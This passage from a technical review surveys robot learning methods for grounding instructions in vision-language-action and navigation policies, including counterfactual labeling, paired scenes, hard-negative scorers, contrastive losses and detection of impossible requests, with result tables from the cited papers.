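| Object | 38.3 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 23.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Goal | 41.3 | 51.8 | 55.5 | 20.6 | 40.7 | 35.7 |
| Long | 12.7 | 29.5 | 34.7 | 19.5 | 22.3 | 22.5 |

Averaged over the suites, the full method raised position-swap success from 36% to 59% and task-change success from 21% to 28%. The new data account for about 20 of the 23 points gained on position swaps. The paired loss added 2 to 5 points on three suites and nothing on Object. Its largest apparent gain was on Long, but results there varied between training runs by about as much as the gain. On task changes, the new data alone averaged about 30%, slightly better than the full method. This is unsurprising, because the two members of a pair share an instruction and so give no direct practice in responding to a different one.

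The paired loss did more on CALVIN, whose recordings already include the same instructions at desks with different layouts. Pairing these existing demonstrations raised the share of five-task chains that π0.5 completed from 58% to 76%. Adding mirrored and shifted scenes gave 71% with pairing and 66% without, but those policies saw a much smaller share of their larger dataset in the same training time. Each CALVIN figure comes from one training run. Pairing may also change how often each demonstration appears in training, so the 18-point gain may not come entirely from seeing both scenes together.

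### What more of the same data leaves unlearned

Extra demonstrations from the original scenes did not have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues increased the LIBERO training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, position-swap success changed by less than 5 points on three suites and fell from 39.6% to 23.8% on Object. Reinforcement learning in the original scenes changed the standard policy's position-swap and task-change scores by no more than 4 points. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerturBot* that new demonstrations cannot favor the intended rule over the shortcut if they preserve the old correlations.

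ECT has the same limitation for anything that stays constant across its added scenes. On the Spatial suite, Chen and colleagues changed the destination in the instruction and counted how often the policy still put the bowl in its original place. The official π0.5 did so in 29 of 30 runs, and the ECT policy in 3 of 30. The researchers had also trained different parts of the network in the two policies, so ECT may not account for the whole difference. But when the instruction named a different object, both policies still picked up the bowl.

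The training data paired the same destination words with different places, mainly through the Goal suite. But every Spatial instruction named the same black bowl, and mirroring the scene did not change that. To learn the object's name there, the policy would need demonstrations in similar scenes with instructions that name a different object. CAST adds this kind of contrast by keeping the observation and varying the instruction and the action.

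## Adding alternative instructions with the actions they call for

Counterfactual labeling takes the observation from one moment in a recording and adds an instruction that the robot could have followed there but did not, along with the action that instruction requires. A recording of a robot driving straight down a corridor can then also serve as an example of "move along the left wall". The method targets the scene shortcut by changing the instruction while keeping the scene, the reverse of the ECT method of Chen and colleagues. A language model can write the new instruction, but the action is harder to obtain because no robot ever performed it.

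### How CAST produces the missing action

*CAST* (Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories; Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses navigation recordings from wheeled robots, four-legged robots and larger vehicles. It first cuts each recording into short segments based only on the robot's motion. A large enough change of heading marks a turn. If there is none for 10 steps, the segment counts as going forward or stopping, depending on the distance covered. Each segment gets one of six commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.

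A small network, the atomic policy, then learns to turn a camera image and one of these commands into the next eight steps of motion. This is much easier than following free-form instructions, because the commands were computed from the motion.

The recordings had no instructions, so a vision-language model, GPT-4o, wrote descriptions of what the robot had done, which Glossop and colleagues call hindsight labels. GPT-4o then received the images from the boundaries between segments, along with the commands and the hindsight labels. It picked one of these boundaries, proposed a different instruction and named the command that would carry it out. In the prompt's example, a robot goes forward twice and then turns left toward a door. The alternative is to turn right, with the instruction "Move away from the door on the left". The atomic policy then used the recorded image to turn the new command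 into motion, and the image, instruction and motion became a new training example.

### A lower bound, and a robot in a corridor

Glossop and colleagues justify the method with conditional mutual information. Write o for the observation, ℓ for the full instruction, c for the simple command and a for the action. Their bound is

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

The first term on the right is large when the examples for one observation call for many different commands. The second is small when the instruction makes clear which command is right.

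Suppose a robot is halfway down a corridor and the recording shows it going straight on. With that example alone, the command is always "go forward" and the bound is 0 bits. CAST might add two more:

| Instruction | Command |
|---|---|
| "Go down the middle of the corridor" (recorded) | Go forward |
| "Move along the left wall" | Adjust left |
| "Move along the right wall" | Adjust right |

If the three are equally common, the first term is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the second is 0, so the instruction carries at least 1.58 bits of information about the action. Three instructions that all mean going forward, such as "head for the far door" and "go past the noticeboard", would leave the bound at 0 despite their different wording, because they call for the same action.

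The proof assumes that the command can be determined from the action. This is true of the recorded segments, but in the generated examples the atomic policy produces the motion from a command it is given. If the policy ignored its command and always drove straight, the right-hand side would still be 1.58 bits in the corridor, but the instruction could not be inferred from the motion. The bound therefore holds only to the extent that the atomic policy recognizably carries out its commands. Glossop and colleagues also assume, as they acknowledge, that more mutual information leads to better instruction following.

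### Trials on real robots

The researchers trained CounterfactualVLA by fine-tuning PaliGemma, a vision-language model with three billion parameters, on both the recorded and generated examples. For comparison, they trained a standard VLA from the same model and recordings, but with only the hindsight labels. They tested both on 27 instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen and common area, and a public park, with five trials per instruction. In the object trials, the possible targets stood on opposite sides of the robot's starting position, so the robot could not reach them by driving straight ahead.

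Two further comparisons help explain the result. One used the atomic policy directly, with a vision-language model choosing a command at each step. The other trained a much smaller network on the CAST data. Adding up the results for each instruction gives these successes:

| Type of instruction | CounterfactualVLA | Standard VLA | Atomic policy with planner | Small network, CAST data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
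| Go to an object | 24/45 | 7/45 | 7/45 | 18/45 |
| Keep along or between things | 27/45 | 2/45 | 8/45 | 8/45 |
| Position relative to an object | 17/45 | 14/45 | 11/45 | 18/45 |
| All | 68/135 | 23/135 | 26/135 | 44/135 |

Glossop and colleagues report an average success rate of 53% for CounterfactualVLA, a gain of 27% over the standard VLA. That gain is in percentage points, so the standard VLA's rate would be about 26%. The results in the table come to 50% for CounterfactualVLA and 17% for the standard VLA, a gap of 33 points. In both sets of figures, CounterfactualVLA's success rate is at least double the standard VLA's.

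The planner used the same atomic policy and also relied on a vision-language model, but it succeeded only 19% of the time. It had to choose a sensible command at every step, and it often failed to recover from a bad choice. A vision-language model that labels old recordings can instead pick the moments when a good alternative is obvious. CoNVOI, a planner that also uses a laser scanner, came closer to CounterfactualVLA, succeeding in 38 of 90 indoor trials compared with 51. The whole difference came from instructions such as "move along the white wall".

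The gains were uneven. When told to go to the left or right of a pillar, the standard VLA succeeded in all ten trials, while CounterfactualVLA succeeded in two. The standard VLA's success is also a reason to doubt that it ignored its instructions altogether.

All of these trials were in navigation. Glossop and colleagues warn that extending CAST to robot arms might take extra work, because its method of splitting recordings into commands relies on navigation commands depending only on the robot's motion, not on the images.

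### The same idea on driving logs

None of these trials directly measures whether a policy acts differently on the same observation when the instruction changes. In *Cartender*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on recorded driving scenes. They gave each policy the same input with two feasible instructions and counted the pair as a success only if the policy fulfilled both. A policy without language fulfilled about 20% of single requests by chance, but it fulfilled no pairs because it responds to both instructions in the same way.

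The policy succeeded on 23.67% of 200 pairs when trained only on the recorded drives and their original instructions. It succeeded on 39.50% when generated alternatives for the same scenes were added, with the same training procedure and budget. This gain of almost 16 percentage points is the clearest evidence that the alternatives themselves help. The complete system reached 57.00%, but it also had a component that estimates whether the scene permits the request, and a reward for following the request.

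A simulator can supply the alternative trajectories. *SimLingo* (2025) uses one to pair a driving scene with several instructions and the trajectories they require. Adding these examples slightly improved the model's ordinary driving, while adding language tasks unconnected to the driving actions made no difference.

### Looking for routes the agent finds hard

Navigation researchers had generated alternative routes with instructions years earlier. In Speaker-Follower, a second network, the speaker, generates instructions for routes picked at random in the training buildings. *Counterfactual Vision-and-Language Navigation via Adversarial Path Sampler* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced the random choice with a network trained to find routes the agent handles badly.

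The sampler walks through a building and produces a route. The researchers replace it with the shortest route between the same endpoints, to match the style of the human-labeled data, and the speaker writes an instruction. The agent then trains on the pair to lower its loss, while the sampler receives that loss as its reward:

min over the agent, max over the sampler, of L(agent; route, instruction)

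The speaker stays fixed. Afterward, the agent trains on all the collected pairs and finally on the human-written instructions. Fu and colleagues compared 17,000 routes from the sampler with 17,000 random ones, using three agents on R2R. The table gives success rates in percent on the validation routes:

| Agent | Seen: none added | Seen: random | Seen: sampler | Unseen: none added | Unseen: random | Unseen: sampler |
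|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 39.4 | 43.7 | 48.2 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 24.2 |
| Speaker-Follower | 51.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 29.9 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| RCM | 47.0 | 61.9 | 63.2 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 47.7 |

Compared with random routes, the sampler added 1.3 to 4.5 percentage points in familiar buildings and 1.6 to 2.7 in new ones. On the separate test set, also in new buildings, it added 0.6 to 1.5 points. Adding random routes had already produced most of the improvement for the two stronger agents. Later work generated far larger sets of routes and instructions.

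The sampler earns the same reward for a high loss whether the agent has something to learn from the route or the speaker has described it badly. Fu and colleagues met a related problem when they let the sampler keep learning in unfamiliar buildings without human-labeled routes. The sampler began to produce loops and back-and-forth routes, which did not help the agent and sometimes hurt it, so they kept the sampler fixed in those buildings.

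### When the right response is to refuse

Some alternative instructions have no correct movement because they mention something that is not in the scene. Ordinary training gives a policy no examples of such instructions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from a LIBERO scene, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. *InstructMove* (2026) found that π0.5 frequently grasped some object even when the instruction named no valid target.

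Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (*Do What?*, 2025) trained a VLA to answer such requests in words. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), adds two kinds of false instruction to simulated demonstrations. The first kind names a plausible object from a related task, such as a safe when the scene has only a jar. The model should say there is no safe and ask whether the user meant the jar. The second kind is absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model should say the object is missing and stop. About 65% of the training episodes had the first kind in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% had the second kind.

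On nine tasks with 25 episodes each, IVA detected every plausible false request and, averaging the results by task, about 96% of the absurd ones. LLARVA, the VLA it builds on, had not been trained to refuse and detected none. On valid requests, IVA succeeded 42.67% of the time and LLARVA 38.67%, a difference well within the margin of error. Learning to refuse therefore did not noticeably reduce overall success on valid requests, although success fell from 40% to 28% on one task, putting money in a safe.

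The paper's headline gain of 50.78% is in percentage points. It refers to the overall score, which averages results on valid and false requests and rose from about 19% to 70%. The abstract of Hsieh and colleagues in the conference's online record gives smaller gains, which do not match the results by task.

A policy may detect impossible instructions almost perfectly without looking at the scene. If "close the blue ..." is followed by "jar" in every valid instruction, the policy can reject "close the blue safe" from the words alone. Ruling this out requires the same instruction to be possible in some scenes and impossible in others.

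It is also easy to make an agent refuse too often. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote navigation instructions so that the target was missing from the named room, and gave agents a "not found" action. They warn that agents trained by imitation can learn to use this action before searching properly, because the demonstrations don't mark when a search is complete. Cartender's feasibility estimate cut execution of impossible requests from 53.36% to 14.18%, but in a related test it also cut fulfillment of possible ones from 61.6% to 43.8%.

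### How generated examples go wrong

The labels can be wrong. Glossop and colleagues call annotation by vision-language models imperfect and note that its quality varies with the model and the prompt. In the corridor example, suppose each instruction came with the right command 70% of the time and with each of the other two 15% of the time. The bound would fall from 1.58 bits to about 0.40. Consistent errors would not lower the bound. If the vision-language model always swapped the left and right walls, the instruction would still determine the action, but the policy would learn the wrong meaning. *Language2Drive* (2026) similarly notes that two driving trajectories can differ greatly while both violate their instructions.

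Checking against the scene helps, and an object's absence is easier to check than a movement. Su and colleagues ran an object detector over every view of the room and rejected any rewritten target the detector found. A manual audit of 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those checked. For Cartender, two reviewers examined 228 instructions labeled as impossible and confirmed 202, or 88.6%. The other 26 might teach the policy to resist requests it could have carried out.

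The generated action may also be one that the robot should not perform. CAST describes no separate check that the motion from its atomic policy avoids obstacles. Cartender tests each proposed trajectory for physical plausibility and comfort, among other things, and only 62% of 14,412 proposals passed. Those that passed scored slightly higher than the recorded drives on an automated measure of driving quality (8.20 against 7.91), but Chen, Zhu and colleagues caution that neither the rule-based tests nor the score guarantees a collision-free trajectory.

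The policy can also pick up on a generator's repetitive wording. CAST's prompts encourage a few sentence patterns, such as "Move past D", and every alternative instruction has to begin with one of six commands. If the invented instructions are worded differently from the descriptions of recorded behavior, the policy could learn to treat the wording as a cue to leave the obvious route. A test for this is to request the recorded behavior in the generator's style and check whether the policy still leaves that route.

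The hardest part to supply is what the robot would have seen next. CAST's new examples end about eight steps after the decision point because the camera never followed the alternative route. They teach the policy how to start along the left wall, but it depends on other recordings with similar views to learn to stay beside it. Fu and colleagues' sampler did not have this problem because R2R has photographs from every viewpoint on the alternative route. Cartender has the same problem as CAST, and its tests score predicted trajectories from fixed recordings without letting the car drive on and respond to what follows. An instruction that contradicts the recorded movement needs no new movement or images, and CounterAlign uses such mismatches to train a scorer.

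## Training a scorer on mismatched instructions and trajectories

A scorer takes an instruction and a trajectory and outputs a number for how well they match. It learns from matching pairs, which come from the recordings, and from mismatched pairs, which a program can make by giving a recording the wrong instruction. Mismatched pairs are easier to make than counterfactual labels but carry less information. For example, pairing "turn right" with a left turn shows that the left turn is wrong, but not what a correct right turn looks like.

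Researchers use scorers to filter generated training data, rank candidate routes so an agent can follow the best one, and reward a policy during training.

### Building hard negatives from one example

The simplest mismatch pairs an instruction with a random trajectory. A scorer can often reject such a pair because a single object is missing, so it learns little about the rest of the instruction. A hard negative alters a matching pair only slightly. In the table's example, the instruction is "Leave the bedroom and turn left. Walk past the sofa. Stop at the stairs", and the route passes through viewpoints A-B-C-D-E. The first six alterations come from Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, and the last from Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation*.

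| Alteration | Result | What the scorer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction swap | "Leave the bedroom and turn right. …" | Which way the route turns |
| Entity swap | "… Walk past the stairs. Stop at the sofa." | The order in which the objects appear |
| Phrase swap | "Walk past the sofa. Leave the bedroom and turn left. …" (other versions drop or repeat a step) | The order and number of the steps |
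| Viewpoint swap | A-B-X-D-E | A single place along the route |
| Random walk | A-B-X-Y-Z | Where the route goes after leaving the original, or only where it ends |
| Path reversal | E-D-C-B-A | The order of the places, or only the first or last one |
| Shuffling | A-D-B-C-E | The order of the places between two fixed ends |

An entity swap leaves every named object on the route, so the scorer cannot reject the pair by recognizing the objects alone. Shuffling keeps the start and finish, so checking only those is not enough either. Reversal is easier to detect because the reversed route ends in the bedroom instead of at the stairs.

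### From altered paths to altered instructions

Huang and colleagues altered only the routes, pairing each instruction with ten wrong ones. These were other routes from the same building, random walks or shuffled versions of the correct route. Their scorer compares every word with every viewpoint. In their illustrated example, a scorer trained with only the first kind of wrong route showed no clear alignment between words and places, except perhaps near the end. They had expected this, because the first or last location is usually enough to reject another route from the same building. A scorer trained with all three kinds matched phrases such as "exit the door" to the right part of the route.

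They then used the scorer to filter instructions that Speaker-Follower generated. An agent trained on the best-scoring 1% succeeded 20.4% of the time in new buildings, compared with 15.4% for one trained on the worst-scoring 1%. Both rates are low because neither agent was trained on human-written instructions.

Zhao and colleagues altered instructions as well as paths. They argued that altered paths teach a scorer to reject a bad route for a good instruction, whereas filtering requires it to reject a bad instruction for a good route. Their scorer converts the instruction and the trajectory into vectors and measures the similarity S between them. The probability of a match is

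p = σ(aS + b)

where σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the model learns a and b. Training raises p for matching pairs and lowers it for altered ones. A second, contrastive loss compares each instruction with the other trajectories in the same training batch.

The table gives the scorer's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good pair above a randomly chosen bad one. Chance is 50%. The last column shows the AUC on unaltered instructions. In that column, human-written instructions count as good, and a generated instruction counts as good if at least two of the three people who followed it reached the goal.

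| Altered pairs in training | Direction swap | Entity swap | Phrase swap | Viewpoint swap | Random walk | Reversal | Good and bad instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 69.7 |
| Entity swap only | 70.3 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 84.4 | 90.9 | 68.5 |
| All instruction changes | 85.1 | 88.6 | 82.5 | 64.9 | 84.3 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| All path changes | 71.7 | 71.4 | 69.8 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 92.2 | 69.4 |
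| Both | 84.6 | 86.7 | 82.2 | 89.1 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 73.7 |

Training on one kind of negative mostly taught the scorer to detect that kind. Training on entity swaps raised detection of entity swaps from 71.0% to 92.7%, but it didn't improve detection of direction swaps or help the scorer tell good instructions from bad ones. The scorer clearly got better at telling good instructions from bad only when training included both altered instructions and altered paths. Training on reversals added little because the scorer already detected 90.2% of them before training on any.

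Zhao and colleagues also ranked about 170,000 generated pairs. Agents trained on the top-ranked pairs consistently did better than agents trained on random samples of the same size, though adding human-written instructions reduced the advantage.

### Ranking routes in a building already explored

*Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web* (Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced VLN-BERT, which chooses among complete routes. An existing agent proposes the routes, VLN-BERT scores each against the instruction, and the robot follows the highest-scoring one. In training, the model picks the correct route from four, only one of which ends within 3 meters of the goal. The wrong routes can be hard to reject because an agent trained to follow instructions proposed them. But because the label depends only on the endpoint, the scorer can do well by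 matching the instruction's last few words to the route's last viewpoint.

Majumdar and colleagues first trained VLN-BERT on about 3.3 million captioned web images, which raised success by 9.2 percentage points. Combined with other models, VLN-BERT reached 73% success on the R2R test set, 4 points above the best published result. VLN-BERT needs stored images of the whole building, so this figure is not comparable with those of agents that enter a building for the first time. Its SPL on the leaderboard was only 0.01 because SPL counts the length of all 30 candidate routes.

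Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021), in *Airbert*, kept this set-up and added a shuffling loss. The model receives a true instruction-route pair, X⁺, and several versions Xₙ⁻ with the order of the images or captions changed. With f as the score, the loss is

L = −log [exp f(X⁺) / (exp f(X⁺) + Σₙ exp f(Xₙ⁻))]

If the true pair and two shuffled versions all score 0, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. Raising the true pair's score to 2 cuts the loss to 0.24.

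Guhur and colleagues compared several additions to VLN-BERT's final training stage:

| Addition | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 59.26% |
| Two more wrong routes | 59.11% |
| An extra loss that emphasizes keywords | 61.37% |
| Two instructions with keywords replaced | 61.63% |
| Two shuffled routes | 61.98% |

Shuffled routes gave the largest gain, 2.7 points, but their lead over replaced keywords is too small to be meaningful. Adding more wrong routes of the usual kind did not help, so the type of negative example mattered more than the number.

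The full Airbert model also trained on images and captions from rental listings. Guhur and colleagues tested whether it could pick the true instruction for a route from a set with ten corrupted versions, where chance is 9.1%. Airbert succeeded 66.6% of the time when the corrupted versions replaced nouns, 61.1% when they swapped nouns and 49.8% when they exchanged left and right. VLN-BERT scored 58.7%, 52.3% and 45.3% on the same tests. Training on shuffled routes may teach a scorer little about left and right because it can reject those routes by the order of the places, without considering the turns.

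### Training the navigator to withstand altered instructions

In *Adversarial Reinforced Instruction Attacker for Robust Vision-Language Navigation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained a navigator on altered instructions without a scorer. At each step, a second network, the attacker, replaces one object or place word with another from the same instruction. The attacker earns a reward when the navigator goes wrong, and the navigator earns one for reaching the original goal despite the change. The navigator also has to identify the replaced word.

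In new buildings, the attack lowered the navigator's success rate only from 48.0% to 46.6%. The rate rose to 49.6% after training against the attacker and to 53.2% after a final stage on normal instructions. Longer training may explain much of this gain, since the 48.0% agent had trained for 40,000 steps and the final stage alone added 200,000 more. Tan and colleagues' agent, which has the same architecture, reached 52.2% without an attacker.

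A scorer learns that an altered instruction no longer fits the route, whereas Lin and colleagues' navigator learns to take the same route despite the change. This helps when the altered word is a mistake, but it could make the navigator less sensitive to a real change in the request. Training the navigator to identify the replaced word helps prevent this, because it has to compare the words with the scene. But the navigator or the attacker may make errors when the original and replacement words both name things in view.

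### Turning the score into a reward

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) used mismatches to train a robot arm without collecting new demonstrations. It trained two scorers, called discriminators. Each takes an observation, an instruction and a short sequence of actions, and estimates the probability that the example is genuine.

- **The adversarial discriminator** learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the policy's own actions for the same observation and instruction.
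- **The relabeling discriminator** learns to tell genuine examples from ones in which another instruction or action from the dataset replaces the original.

The reward combines their outputs, D_adv and D_rel:

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

With w = 0.5, an action that both discriminators rate at 0.9 gets a reward of about −0.11. If the relabeling discriminator's rating falls to 0.1 because the action doesn't fit the instruction, the reward falls to about −1.20.

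Kondoh and colleagues then applied offline reinforcement learning, which improves a policy using recorded data alone. Another network, the critic, estimates each recorded action's advantage A, meaning how much better the action is than usual in that situation. The policy still imitates the demonstrations, but each error now has the weight exp(βA), where β is a constant. An action with βA = 1 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as one with βA = 0. The policy never trains on mismatched pairs, which affect it only by changing how much each demonstrated action counts.

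The table compares ordinary imitation, reinforcement learning with only the adversarial discriminator, and the full method. All three start from π0.5. The figures are success rates in percent from 100 trials each:

| LIBERO suite | Position swap: imitation | Position swap: adversarial only | Position swap: full | Task change: imitation | Task change: adversarial only | Task change: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
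| Spatial | 53 | 56 | 60 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Object | 19 | 49 | 51 | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Goal | 29 | 36 | 41 | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| Long | 6 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 14 | 29 |
| Average | 27 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 31 | 41 |

On position swaps, about 11 of the 14 points gained came without any mismatched instructions. The mismatches and the components that support them added more on task changes, about 10 of the 16 points. They should help most there, because only the task-change test alters the request.

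On a real robot, Kondoh and colleagues ran ten trials with the target objects moved or rotated. The success rate, averaged over the steps of each task, rose from 5% to 20% for moving cutlery, from 48% to 53% for stacking bowls, from 80% to 93% for putting clothes in a basket, and from 60% to 85% for racking dishes. These trials did not change the request, so they provide little evidence about how sensitive the robot is to instructions.

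On CALVIN, the average number of tasks completed per chain rose only from 3.93 to 4.03. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that the policy had already learned much of what the reward could add from CALVIN's larger and more varied data. The method also trains about 12.7 billion parameters, compared with 3.4 billion for imitation, and requires at least five high-memory processors instead of one.

### When part of the pair reveals the mismatch

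A scorer can learn to detect signs of editing instead of mismatches between instruction and route. Swapping "bedroom" and "sofa" in the example gives "Leave the sofa and turn left", which sounds wrong for any route. A shuffled route such as A-D-B-C-E can jump between viewpoints that aren't neighbors, so a scorer can reject it without using the instruction. Airbert probably learned to do more than detect these signs, because training with shuffling improved its choices among candidate routes that were all connected.

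A simple control is to train two more scorers on the same pairs, one with every trajectory blanked out and the other with every instruction blanked out. On new pairs, each should have an AUC near 50%. If the instruction-only scorer reaches 80%, it can detect many of the mismatches from the wording alone, and the full scorer's AUC is weak evidence of grounding.

If the training pairs are built in groups of four, the scorer can't identify matches from the instruction or the trajectory alone. Each group combines two instructions with the two trajectories they describe, giving two matching pairs and two crossed pairs. Each instruction and each trajectory therefore appears once in a match and once in a mismatch.

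CounterAlign avoids odd wording by using real instructions from the dataset, but its examples combine a scene, an instruction and an action, which allows another shortcut. Suppose every soup scene in the data comes with a request for soup. The discriminator can reject "pick up the butter" because that request never occurs with the scene, and a substituted action because the movement doesn't suit the scene. It can do both without comparing the instruction with the action, so the reward reproduces the scene shortcut.

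A discriminator that doesn't receive the action can serve as a control for this shortcut. If it still detects most of the replaced instructions, the scenes are enough to identify them. The shortcut isn't available in LIBERO Goal, because all ten tasks share a scene. On task changes, the mismatches and their supporting components raised scores most in LIBERO Goal, by 17 points, but they also raised them by 15 in LIBERO Long, so the results don't show how much the shortcut matters.

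### Altered instructions that are still true

Some altered pairs still match. If a phrase swap drops the middle step, the remaining instruction, "Leave the bedroom and turn left. Stop at the stairs," still describes the route correctly. A swapped viewpoint may be only a few steps from the original and show the same sofa. Labeling such pairs as mismatches teaches the scorer to penalize short instructions or harmless differences.

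In Zhao and colleagues' trials, people could often still reach the goal using an altered instruction. They succeeded with 75.1% of unaltered human-written instructions, 62.6% after a phrase swap, 58.9% after a direction swap and 51.3% after an entity swap. Some people probably recovered from real errors in the instructions by looking around, so these figures overstate how many altered instructions were still true. The altered instructions still guided people better than generated ones did in the same buildings, where people succeeded with 42.3% of instructions from Speaker-Follower and 47.7% of those from Tan and colleagues' generator.

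Robot tasks have the same problem at the level of single movements. If two tasks begin with the same reach, swapping their instructions does not create a mismatch until the movements diverge. Kondoh and colleagues therefore check whether demonstrations of the other instruction contain a similar view and movement. If the similarity is too high, they don't use the pair as a negative, and if it is too low, they discard the pair as too easy. When they replace both the instruction and the action, the new pair may be correct, so they treat it as unlabeled. The similarity measures are rules of thumb, and some wrong labels may remain.

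### Getting from a better scorer to a better policy

A scorer can give a policy a better starting point, but a good scorer does not guarantee a policy that follows instructions. Huang and colleagues started a navigation agent from the scorer's language and vision networks. Training those networks to match instructions and paths raised the agent's success in new buildings from 41.1% to 44.8%, and adding a task of predicting the next view raised it to 46.1%. On REVERIE, where an agent has to find a distant object, a policy built on Airbert succeeded 30.3% of the time in the test buildings, compared with 23.6% for the same policy built on VLN-BERT.

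Such gains may not come from better use of language. *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023) found that replacing generated pretraining instructions with nonsensical or irrelevant ones could have little effect on two navigation agents' later performance. Pretraining with the nonsensical or irrelevant instructions was still better than using only the clean human data. The agents may have benefited mainly from seeing more routes. If so, a scorer that selects better instructions would add little.

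CounterAlign's reward can change how much each demonstrated action counts, but it cannot supply actions missing from the data. If the soup was always on the left in the demonstrations, reweighting them cannot create an example of reaching for it on the right. The gains on position swaps may come from strengthening grounding that π0.5 already had, since Zhang and colleagues found that the model could sometimes locate a moved object.

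To check whether the policy has acquired the scorer's ability to match instructions to trajectories, the tester can use Cartender's test with pairs of feasible instructions for the same scene. For a fair comparison, the tester can run the same test on a policy that received the same extra training but with the instructions randomly reassigned among the trajectories.

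## Contrastive training of instruction and trajectory representations

Contrastive training uses matches and mismatches to train the agent's own encoders instead of a separate scorer. An encoder turns an instruction or a trajectory into a vector, called its representation. The loss is lower when matching items have similar vectors and mismatched items have dissimilar ones. The other examples in the training batch can serve as mismatches, so nobody has to build them. This is useful for robot datasets, which contain only successful demonstrations, as *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) points out.

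### How the loss works

The standard contrastive loss is InfoNCE. In a batch of N pairs, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between trajectory i and instruction j, usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The loss for trajectory i is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

The sum covers all N instructions, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss trains the encoders to identify which of the N instructions belongs to the trajectory. Many methods add a second loss for the reverse task, choosing a trajectory for each instruction. Airbert's shuffling loss has the same form, but its incorrect candidates are altered copies of the correct pair.

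If a trajectory has a similarity of 0.8 with its own instruction and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with three others, and τ is 0.2, the four exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1.6 and 1.0. The correct instruction then gets a probability of 0.91, and the loss is 0.09. Replacing the instruction at 0.2 with a near-copy of the correct one, which has "left" in place of "right" and a similarity of 0.7, raises that exponential from 2.7 to 33.1. The correct instruction's probability falls to 0.60, and the loss rises to 0.50. The loss pushes each wrong instruction away in proportion to its probability, so the near-copy receives about 93% of the push. With τ at 1, the same replacement would raise the loss only from 0.91 to 1.05.

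Batch size also limits how much mutual information a contrastive loss can guarantee between the paired items. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026) uses a known result that this mutual information is at least log N − L, where N is the batch size and L is the average loss. The bound can never exceed log N, which is 2 bits for a batch of 4 and 8 bits for a batch of 256. Methods with small batches therefore often keep a memory bank of vectors from earlier batches as extra negatives.

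### Comparing routes with routes and instructions with instructions

Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning (CITL), from *Contrastive Instruction-Trajectory Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), adds three losses to a navigation agent's usual training. Two are coarse, comparing whole routes or whole instructions, and one is fine, comparing the steps within an instruction:

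| Loss | What should be similar | What should be dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory (coarse) | Routes with the same start and end, with at most 1.2 times the steps of the shortest | Routes with the same start and end but at least 1.4 times the steps; other routes |
| Instruction (coarse) | Rewordings made with synonyms, a language model or back-translation | The same instruction with its steps shuffled or repeated; other instructions |
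| Sub-instruction (fine) | Neighboring steps of one instruction | Steps farther apart; steps of other instructions |

CITL replaces InfoNCE with circle loss, which gives each pair a weight that grows as its similarity moves away from the ideal. With the settings Liang and colleagues used, a negative with a similarity of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.35. A selection step first discards negatives that are already easy to reject, along with any whose similarity is above 0.75, on the assumption that they are matches.

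They tested the losses on R2R in new buildings, without generated instructions:

| Losses added | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.17% | 52.90% |
| Sub-instruction | 58.24% | 53.58% |
| Trajectory | 60.90% | 55.47% |
| Instruction | 61.00% | 55.17% |
| All three | 62.11% | 55.83% |

The choice of negatives accounted for much of the gain. With InfoNCE and a memory bank but no selection of negatives, the trajectory loss gave 57.47%, hardly better than no contrastive loss. Selecting negatives raised this to 59.17%, and also using circle loss gave the 60.90% in the table. The benefit was smaller when the agent had more data. When training included generated instructions, CITL left the strongest agent's success at 63% in the validation buildings and raised it from 63% to 64% in the test buildings.

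On R4R, which joins R2R routes end to end, success in new buildings rose from 41.2% to 44.4%. But nDTW, which measures how closely the agent follows the described path, rose only from 36.8% to 37.4%. The trajectory loss may partly explain this small gain, since it treats two routes to the same goal as equivalent even when the instruction describes only one.

### Matching words with places

CITL compares routes only with routes and instructions only with instructions, as Du, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DELAN*, point out. Their method compares the two directly. Many navigation agents encode the instruction, the history of visited places and the current view separately, then combine them in a fusion network. DELAN applies InfoNCE before fusion, at two levels:

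- **Instruction and history:** the similarity is an average of four scores, which compare the whole instruction and its individual words with the whole route and its individual viewpoints.
- **Landmarks and observations:** a language model extracts the nouns from the instruction, such as "couch", and the loss compares them with the views at each step.

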